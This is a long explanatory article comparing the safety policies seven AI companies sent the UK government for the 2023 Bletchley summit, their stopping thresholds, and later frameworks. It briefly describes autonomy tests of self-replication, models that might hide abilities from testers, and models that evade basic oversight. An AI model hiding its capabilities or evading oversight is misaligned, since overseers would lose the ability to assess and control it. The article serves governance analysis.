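# The AI safety policies that seven companies published for the UK government in 2023: what they said and what followed

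## What the UK government asked for and what the companies sent

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first major international meeting on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, it asked leading AI developers to publish how they kept their systems safe. Seven companies did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These 2023 responses cover nine areas, from testing new models to protecting them against theft. The government's companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists 42 practices that readers could look for in the companies' policies.

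The companies did not have to reply. The documents are useful mainly because seven competitors answered roughly the same questions within a few weeks of each other, so readers can compare the answers with one another and with what each company later did.

The summit dealt with frontier AI, which the government defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. But Google DeepMind (2023) used "frontier" for a coming generation of models that it hoped would far exceed existing ones, and OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* has a similar definition. Under these definitions, either company's promises about frontier models might not cover the models already on the market.

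### How the request came about

In March 2023 the government published a white paper setting out a flexible approach to AI, based on five principles. It later presented its request to the companies as an example of that approach. Formal talks with other countries and a number of AI developers began on 4 September, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement. One of the government's five objectives for the summit was to settle which measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, and the request for policies served that objective most directly. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, sent the request to the companies in September.

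Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives a good idea of what the government asked. Each of its nine sections opens with a paragraph addressed to the recipient ("Please describe..."), and these paragraphs look very much like the government's own questions. The questions are fairly pointed, covering under what conditions a company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing a model, how quickly it dealt with reported faults, and how it measured whether its monitoring for misuse worked. Where a company replied with a general account of its values, the vagueness came from the company and not from the questions.

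Google DeepMind wrote that Donelan had asked it about seven areas, while Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK Government all counted nine. It is unclear why the numbers differ. Google DeepMind's response covers all nine subjects, but its cross-references give "Section 7" for both safety research and its watermarking tool, which the published list puts in separate areas. An early version of the letter may have grouped some subjects together, or it could equally be a numbering mistake.

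Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives 5 October as the date of the company's reply, which became public three weeks later. Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI dated their responses 26 October, and the official release followed on Friday 27 October, the same day as the government guide. The UK Government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies and leaves out Inflection, whose response is dated 30 October. By the eve of the summit the list had grown to seven, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* by So8res (2023), the forum name of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

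The companies were answering a letter from September, and Anthropic replied three weeks before the government published its guide. However, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November, the government described the companies as responding to the guide. It had shown them the guide before publication, but did not say how long before.

The questions and the guide do not always match. For example, the question Amazon reproduced on training data mentions privacy, copyright and bias, while the guide has a good deal on finding data that could give a model dangerous abilities, such as information about making weapons. A company that wrote nothing on that subject may not have been asked about it, and anyone who scores the 2023 responses against the 42 practices should allow for this.

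Around the time of the request, the government was also setting up a body that could test models itself. Earlier in 2023 it had set aside £100 million for an expert group, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. On 26 October, the day before the policies came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee chair, described the institute as a more permanent structure for the taskforce. The institute's job was to examine and test new kinds of AI, and the companies at the summit agreed to work with it on testing their models before release. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

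### The guide, its nine areas and the White House commitments

The government called its guide a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not policy that companies must enact. It recommended no particular combination of practices. Some of the practices were already in use at some companies, while others were ideas that academics and civil society groups were discussing. The government acknowledged that a few might prove infeasible or undesirable.

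Outsiders contributed a lot to the guide. The government thanked, among others, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. They commented on drafts, discussed research questions and suggested practices. The guide is therefore a decent record of what people working on AI safety in 2023 thought a careful company might do, but it is weaker as a standard because no company had agreed to it.

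Six of the nine areas came separately from the White House commitments, the voluntary safety pledges that leading AI companies began making to the US government in July 2023. All seven companies in the British exercise had signed them. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models by attacking them, to share information about dangers, to protect unreleased models from theft, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and to study the risks to society. They also promised to use AI to address society's major problems. Amazon described the commitments as applying to future models more powerful overall than any then released, which again largely excluded existing products.

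| Area in the government guide | What it concerns | Practices | Overlaps with the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Fixing in advance the levels of risk at which a company adds precautions or pauses | 7 | No |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models, including by playing the part of an attacker or misuser | 4 | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Informing governments, other developers, users and the public | 3 | Yes |
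| Security controls including securing model weights | Protecting systems and the learned numbers (weights) that make up a model | 8 | Yes |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report faults | 3 | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other means of recognising AI output | 3 | Yes |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Safety research and tools for defence | 4 | Yes |
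| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Filters, monitoring and limits on users | 6 | No |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for dangerous, private, biased or illegal material | 4 | No |

The UK government added three areas: scaling, misuse and data. The guide puts scaling first because it is meant to connect the rest. For example, test results feed into a decision about whether to go ahead. For misuse and data, the government wrote that managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had already promised. I think a company's answers in these three areas reveal more than its other answers, because it could not rely on a pledge it had already made in Washington.

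The number of practices in an area is a poor guide to the area's importance. Security has eight partly because the government included ordinary good practice for any firm with secrets, such as staff screening and plans for responding to a break-in. A single practice can also cover a lot, and the one on outside testing contains eight recommendations, including that testers should have enough time, be able to retrain the model, and see versions of it without its safety measures. It is a matter of judgement whether a company that follows only two of those recommendations has adopted the practice.

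### Seven companies and their documents

The UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023) page on the summit website links to every company's policy under the same nine headings, which makes the policies look more uniform than they are. They differ in good part because the companies were in different lines of business.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each built leading models and let customers use them without handing over the weights. Customers usually got access through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, sent a progress report of under 3,000 words, much of it about what the company had done since making the White House commitments. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that develops the Claude models, published a separate page for each of the nine areas. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,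 wrote about 12,000 words. It covered vulnerability reports and misuse under one heading because it considered them closely connected, and it added a section called "AI for Good", which matches the eighth White House promise but no area on the British list.

Microsoft and Amazon were in a more complicated position because both sold access to models that other companies had made. Microsoft announced its response in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) as an update on work already under way. The response is a long paper with footnotes, in which Microsoft ties each area to its July pledges and separates the pledges it shared with other companies from those it had made alone. Microsoft worked closely on frontier models with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 ran in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and it asked readers to consider the two companies' responses together. That is reasonable enough, but it makes it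 hard for a reviewer to decide how much of OpenAI's policy to credit to Microsoft.

Amazon had its own language models, called Titan, and also ran Bedrock, a cloud service where customers could use Titan or models from other developers, including Anthropic and Meta. Amazon judged that Titan added no safety risk beyond what a person could already do with internet access, so it is doubtful whether Titan counted as frontier AI. Amazon still wrote around 7,000 words, many of them about the general security of its cloud business, including who may enter a data centre and for how long.

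Meta differed from the other companies because its main language model, Llama 2, was open-weight. People could download the weights and run or alter the model on their own machines, and Meta could not recall it. The government wrote the misuse section of its guide with APIs in mind, and acknowledged there that many of the methods are unavailable to a developer that releases its weights. Meta (2023) did not explain what it did instead. Under misuse it wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer on vulnerability reports. It also repeated a passage praising the White House commitments, almost word for word, under four of its headings.

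Four of the seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work out good practice, support safety research and share information between companies and governments. OpenAI said that by October a working group in the forum was designing a confidential channel for AI developers to warn each other about dangerous abilities in their models. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024.

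Inflection, the late arrival, was a young company that trained its own models for a personal chatbot called Pi. Inflection (2023) covered the nine areas in its own order and in a little over 2,000 words. Several of its answers end with a next step. The company said it would open its reward scheme for reported faults more widely to the public before the end of the year, publish a technical paper on safety, and release research on the psychology of AI companions as it entered 2024. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder and most of the staff. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses, but it no longer competed to build the most capable models, which most of its policy was about.

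## What the companies said in 2023 about when they would stop

The first of the nine areas, responsible capability scaling, covers how a company decides whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, and what would make the company stop. "Scaling" means building more capable models, usually by using more computing power to train them. The idea is that a company should settle these questions early, because by the time it has a dangerous model, it has also spent a great deal of money and has competitors to worry about.

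### How the government's scheme works

The UK Government divided the subject into seven practices, which are easiest to follow as a sequence. A company first assesses a model's risks, before training as well as before release, because someone could steal a dangerous model that the company never meant to publish. It then sets risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that trigger a planned response. For each threshold it names the precautions it will take, and after taking them it checks how much risk remains. It also adapts the precautions to the model's stage of use. The company should release a model on a small scale, or in a form it can withdraw, before any wide or irreversible release.

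If a model reaches a threshold before the precautions are ready, the company pauses training or restricts access. The government wanted companies to prepare for this, for instance by warning customers that they might lose access. The company tells the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and again before release, once it has dealt with the risk. Named people inside the company are responsible for the decisions, and outsiders have some way of checking that it followed its own policy.

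Most of this depends on the thresholds. The government gave a useful test for them, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met one. For example, a company might aim not to release a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. That aim is sensible, but it would fail the test because people will disagree about what "significantly" means. The company would have to turn it into something observable, such as a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks.

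The government wrote that the science of testing models was too young for any set of tests to catch every risk reliably, so companies should also consider expert forecasts, surprising results from open-ended testing and information from other developers. It also suggested setting thresholds below the point of real danger, in case a model overshoots them. This is good advice, but the more a company relies on its own judgement, the less likely outsiders are to reach the same conclusion.

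### Anthropic's safety levels

Only Anthropic had a finished policy of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the page it wrote for the UK government, briefly summarises the policy. The policy deals with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

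| Level | What puts a model there | Precautions for holding the weights | Precautions for using or releasing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of level 3 | Model cards, rules for users, training the model to refuse harmful requests |
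| 3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Security that most criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat, and that states could beat only at significant expense | Experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail; automatic detection of misuse |
| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2 and thought that other leading models probably belonged there too. A model counts as level 3 if it can reach the dangerous ability that defines that level with extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. Safety training does not keep a model out of level 3, because someone who stole the model could probably undo that training for less than this amount.

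The two thresholds for level 3 differ a lot in quality. For autonomy, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could gather resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. One is to write a program that spreads across a small network of badly protected computers, and another is to add a feature to open-source software. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks, or three of the five. Anthropic chose such a low pass rate for each task because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily improve.

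Two observers with the same test records should nearly always agree on whether a model has passed three tasks. Anthropic's main text described the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate", and only the appendix makes clear that a model would meet it by succeeding once in ten tries at three of the five tasks and never at the other two, an overall success rate of 6%. Anthropic also called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

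The misuse threshold is much vaguer. A model crosses it if it would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic had no number or list of tasks to define this. It planned to begin with biological weapons and work out with specialists which attacks were plausible, which abilities would help an attacker, and how to test for them. It admitted that people disagreed about each of these steps. This threshold fails the government's test because a biologist and a security official could read the same conversations with a model and disagree about whether the help was "substantial".

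Anthropic was more precise about when it would test. It promised to test every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods. Anthropic also designed the tests to give a warning early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. Suppose danger begins at 600 units, so the tests give a warning at 100. A model that just misses that threshold at 99 units would be tested again by 396, still well short of 600. The margin holds only if Anthropic has correctly guessed the level at which danger begins.

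Anthropic promised to pause training and study the model if a test was triggered before the next level's security was ready. If the model turned out to be close to the next level, training would not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which makes the promise more believable.

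Anthropic could get around the pause in two ways. If it concluded that a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and carry on. This is reasonable in principle, since a bad test should not hold up a company forever, but it lets the company set aside the result of its own test. Any amendment needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic also said that, only in consultation with governments, it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

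Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. Until then, it guessed that a level 4 model might be the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or be able to copy itself and survive in the real world, or greatly speed up a malicious developer's AI research. It warned that the final version would probably look quite different. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

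### OpenAI, Microsoft and their joint board

OpenAI did not yet have a policy but wrote that it was developing one, which would cover cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The policy would explain how OpenAI tested for these dangers, what it would do about them and who would oversee the decisions. A new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, was responsible for developing it. The response gives no thresholds for the policy, so the government's test cannot be applied to it. OpenAI published the policy that December, and Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that only models scoring "medium" risk or below could be deployed.

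The planned policy has two names because OpenAI later edited its response. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, OpenAI calls it a "Preparedness Framework" and explains that it avoided the term "Responsible Scaling Policy" because better algorithms can make a model far more capable without a large increase in scale. Soares quoted the same sentence in his So8res post, but with the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Microsoft also used that name in its response, and it still appears on OpenAI's companion page about the Preparedness team.

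OpenAI must therefore have changed the text after Soares quoted it, although the archive lists the document under its original date. The edited passage still describes the policy in the future tense, so OpenAI probably updated only the name. A historian reading the archived copy might still wrongly conclude that OpenAI was using the new name at the time of the summit.

OpenAI already had a working check on releases, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model above them needed the board's approval before either company could deploy it. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, well before any government asked for them. Staff at the companies prepared a file on each model for the board, recording the risks they had looked for, the results of adversarial testing and what they had done in response.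 Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, and could add safeguards and measure whether they worked.

The board was more than a plan, since it had reviewed at least one important model, GPT-4. But OpenAI acknowledged that it dealt only with deployment, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain capability. If a model were dangerous merely to possess, the board would review it too late. Neither company published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell which models needed approval. It is also unclear how many models the board had reviewed. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first eligible deployment, while Microsoft wrote that the process had covered "several frontier models", including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the other models came later, but the companies did not name them.

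On developing new models, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy, so neither company had a published rule for halting training at the time of the summit. Microsoft also supported an internationally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models, but did not say in its response how capable a model would have to be to need a licence. The companies both write and enforce all of these policies, a weakness that licensing would help with.

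### Google DeepMind, Inflection, Amazon and Meta

Among the companies without a finished policy, Google DeepMind gave the most detail about a possible one. It was "exploring" a range of risk categories, with recommended precautions for each. Before training a model, staff would choose a category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving some margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not performing much better than expected. After training, the precautions for the original category would apply unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. This is a good design, because anyone who wants fewer precautions has to make the case for relaxing them.

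But Google DeepMind left out most of what an observer would need. It did not define the categories or say what would happen if a model exceeded its forecast. It thought that current models were unlikely to need these methods, and in the meantime it relied on a council of its senior leaders to recommend whether to go ahead with a model. It also said that deciding what test result is "safe enough" is a value judgement that someone has to make legitimately. That is true, but a company that releases models makes this judgement whether or not it writes it down.

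Under Inflection's policy, a model that failed its internal evaluations could not launch, and a safety team independent of the product teams could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Inflection promised to increase the size of its models in stages and check their safety at each stage. But it did not publish the standards, and the examples it gave were mostly everyday harms such as hateful or explicit material. It also did not say what result would make it stop training a larger model.

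Amazon gave a method for judging when it would be unsafe to continue, but it set no conditions. It compared its Titan models with internet access alone, much as Anthropic did for misuse, but did not say how much added risk would be too much. Amazon wrote that scientists still needed to agree on what a capability is, understand how capabilities relate to risk, and find ways to provably limit how an AI uses its abilities. These are real problems, but Anthropic wrote a provisional rule despite facing them too.

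Meta did not answer the question. Under this heading it described its research teams, its recent releases and the White House commitments, and called the summit an opportunity to explore what else might be needed. A threshold for stopping would matter more for Meta than for most of the others, because it cannot recall a model once it has released the weights. Elsewhere it accepted that not every model is suitable for an open-source licence, but did not say what would make one unsuitable. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have since published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

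In his post, Soares objected that developers scale up by default and that even the most conscientious ones give only vague conditions for stopping. He would have been less alarmed if they had held off scaling by default and named the conditions that would justify scaling further, which none of the seven companies proposed.

### The argument for numerical limits

In March 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). It compared only Anthropic's policy, the original example, with the government guide, in closer detail but without scores. The researchers counted 27 detailed recommendations in the guide's section on scaling. Four of them each picked six that seemed essential, and they kept those that at least two had chosen.

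The reviewers praised Anthropic for committing to a pause and planning for one. They also liked that it required results as well as procedures. At level 4, for example, Anthropic expected to need positive evidence that a model was safe, not just tests that had failed to find a danger. They were less happy with its dealings with outsiders. Anthropic had written about consulting governments before loosening its rules in an emergency, and about working with the authorities on the worst cases of misuse, but it had not promised to tell anyone in government that a model had crossed a threshold. It had also included external audits only in its sketch of level 4. The reviewers wanted outside checks by level 3, covering individual test results as well as the testing methods.

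The reviewers mainly complained that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had met Anthropic's thresholds. They proposed setting limits on "societal risk", the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. They relied on a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues, which found that limits for events with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest, a Czech rule for hazardous facilities, may be unrealistic for many of them. The reviewers tentatively suggested choosing a limit from this range for level 4 and one a hundred times lower for level 3, both applied to the risk before any precautions.

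Biological weapons illustrate the difference this would make. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, is above 1% a year. Anthropic's tentative level 4 would begin when AI became the primary source of risk in such a field. The reviewers took this to mean that AI would have to add about as much risk as already existed, or another 1% a year. The loosest limit in the survey is 0.01% a year, so AI could add up to a hundred times that much risk before it reached level 4. If level 4 began at 0.01%, level 3 would begin at 0.0001%, or one in a million a year.

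A relative threshold also changes whenever the risk without AI changes. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% to reach level 4. If better defences reduced it, a model could reach level 4 without becoming any more dangerous. Estimates of the risk without AI also vary, so an unscrupulous company could choose a high one and report that its model was far below the threshold.

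The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which had clearly labelled its description of level 4 as a guess. An absolute limit also requires some baseline, because someone still has to decide which disasters would have happened without AI. But the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it. Even if the existing risk were only 0.1% a year, level 4 would begin at ten times the loosest limit.

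A more serious objection is that nobody can yet measure such risks. Under the loosest limit, a model would reach level 4 by raising the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.01%. No record of past attacks could reveal a difference that small. Tests of the model would not settle it either, because they don't measure how often someone will use it to kill a thousand people. They may not even show everything the model can do. Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out that a test gives examples of a model's abilities, not their upper limit, and that small changes in the request can alter the result. They cited research in which offering a model a $300,000 tip improved its performance. Future models might also have incentives to hide their abilities from testers.

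The reviewers accepted that very low probabilities are hard to measure and that even a rough numerical estimate may be impossible for some risks. They suggested using descriptions in words alongside the numbers, and wanted a government agency or an industry body to set a common standard eventually. Such a standard would settle the limit and partly answer Google DeepMind's question about who may legitimately choose it, but it would not settle whether a particular model had crossed it. Two experts could accept a limit of 1 in 10,000 and still differ a thousandfold in their estimates for the same model, in which case the number would meet the government's test no better than the word "substantial". By contrast, anyone can count how many of Anthropic's autonomy tasks a model passes, but the reviewers noted that it is hard to say how much danger to society a pass represents.

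## How the stopping rules changed after 2023

In October 2023 Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies with a finished rule for when it would stop. By February 2025 all but Inflection had one. The new rules are mostly clearer than the 2023 responses about which abilities count as dangerous. They are weaker on what a company will do when a model has those abilities, because several companies now let themselves take fewer precautions if their competitors do.

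### The Seoul commitments

Much of the pressure to write these rules came from the next international summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including all seven that had published policies for the UK government, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

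The pledge is stronger than anything most of the companies had promised in 2023, and it covers training as well as release. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them. METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including xAI, Nvidia, and six of the seven that published policies in 2023. Inflection, the seventh, also signed the pledge but was not in the comparison. METR found that the frameworks shared many elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The comparison used Anthropic's policy from before a 2026 rewrite, which substantially changed the company's conditions for halting.

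### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after describing the plan to the British government. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each risk area. It could deploy only models rated medium or below, and could keep developing only those rated high or below. The ratings took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could release a very capable model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below.

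The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in the company's work. The two remaining thresholds now describe what a model can do, and the company decides on safeguards separately.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
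| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

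OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it must "halt further development" until it does. This is the clearest stopping rule for training that any of the seven companies has written. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

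The thresholds are a big improvement on the 2023 response, which had none, but most would still fail the British government's test, because experts can disagree about "meaningful" help as easily as about "substantial" help. The self-improvement threshold comes closest to passing, since OpenAI gave the example of a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in only four weeks. But OpenAI would see this sign only after several months of extremely fast progress, when it should already have halted.

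OpenAI fixed one problem with relative thresholds by comparing the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. If it used present-day tools as the baseline, each new generation of chatbots would make the next one look less dangerous. Google now uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 in one of its thresholds for weapons.

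But OpenAI brought competitors back in at a later stage, by allowing itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the last one sets a very low minimum if the other developer has almost no safeguards. A more reckless competitor also makes it easier for OpenAI to conclude that lowering its requirements would add little risk, because the competitor's model already accounts for most of the overall risk.

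OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, although it was one of the four dangers the company had named to the British government. OpenAI thought that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its rules for users were a better way to deal with it. The company covered the subject again, as "harmful manipulation", in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. There it describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, because it considers its approach to manipulation exploratory.

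The 2026 document, which does not replace the Preparedness Framework, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company decides what is acceptable using "holistic judgment", so this rule is less precise than the older one about halting development.

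### Google's framework and its AI Principles

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The company's *Frontier Safety* page lists three later versions, dated February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The risk categories that Google DeepMind had sketched for the British government became Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted five Critical Capability Levels in the latest version, along with two lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

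In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if a model set off its warning tests before the precautions were ready. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets easier conditions for continuing. When a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, Google has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development".

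Google can therefore go on training such a model as long as the weights are secure enough. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but may accept a lower one if competitors protect similar models no better. Google also considers competitors when it decides on a release. If another company's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own model probably adds little risk. OpenAI treats this situation as an exception that it has to confirm and announce, while Google treats it as one of several ordinary factors and has no duty to announce that it changed the decision.

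Google's reasoning has some merit. A criminal who can already get dangerous help from one model gains little from a second. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and safeguards on the second model would start to matter if the first developer improved its own. Google itself wrote that some precautions have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The 2023 plan began with a risk category chosen before training. Under the new framework, Google must complete a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company, though it also tests versions during development. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels so that it has warning when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

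The rules for internal use are stricter where the danger comes from the model itself. One tracked level covers a model that understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". When a model reaches that level, Google assesses the risk of using it inside the company and adds safeguards if necessary, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google's 2023 response had nothing this definite about internal use.

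One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower levels and stronger security but criticises the framework's dependence on internal judgement. Its complaint about the new governance section is correct. Google requires "the appropriate governance function" to approve risky releases, but the section is one short paragraph and does not say who that is.

Google has also withdrawn a promise that Google DeepMind relied on in its 2023 response. The response cited Google's AI Principles, which since 2018 had listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, the day it released the second version of its safety framework. It promised instead to use human oversight and to follow widely accepted principles of international law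 and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

The safety framework does not replace the deleted pledges. It deals with people who misuse a model, while the pledges limited what Google could knowingly build for a customer. For risks outside the framework, Google still refers readers to its AI Principles, as it did in its 2023 response, but the principles no longer include the promise about weapons.

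### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. In 2023, Meta had skipped the question about stopping. It answered that question in its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. It does not release a model that would help significantly but not enough to make such an attack possible.

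The word "uniquely" seems to exclude a model that offers only what attackers can already get elsewhere. Meta's threshold may therefore also depend on what competitors have released, even before Meta considers any safeguards. A company that released the second open-weight model capable of helping with an attack could argue that the first had already made the attack possible.

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and promised not to deploy a model that crossed one without appropriate safeguards. This was real progress, because in 2023 Amazon had described a method for measuring added risk without saying how much was too much, but its central promise is about deployment. Microsoft went further in its Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as OpenAI's later document. It promised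 to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, and to wait until its methods improved. In 2023 it had only referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy on this point.

Microsoft's earlier check on releases, the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI, may not have worked well. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that some OpenAI staff believed the new version contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later withdrew the denial.

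The test came before the 2023 responses, so it did not break a promise made to the British government. But both companies had used GPT-4 as their example of how the board worked, and neither mentioned India. A reader in October 2023 would reasonably have thought that nobody outside the companies had used the model before the board approved it. A rule about deployment also needs to define deployment, because a company can easily regard a small trial as part of testing, even when its users are ordinary members of the public.

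### Anthropic and the pause promise

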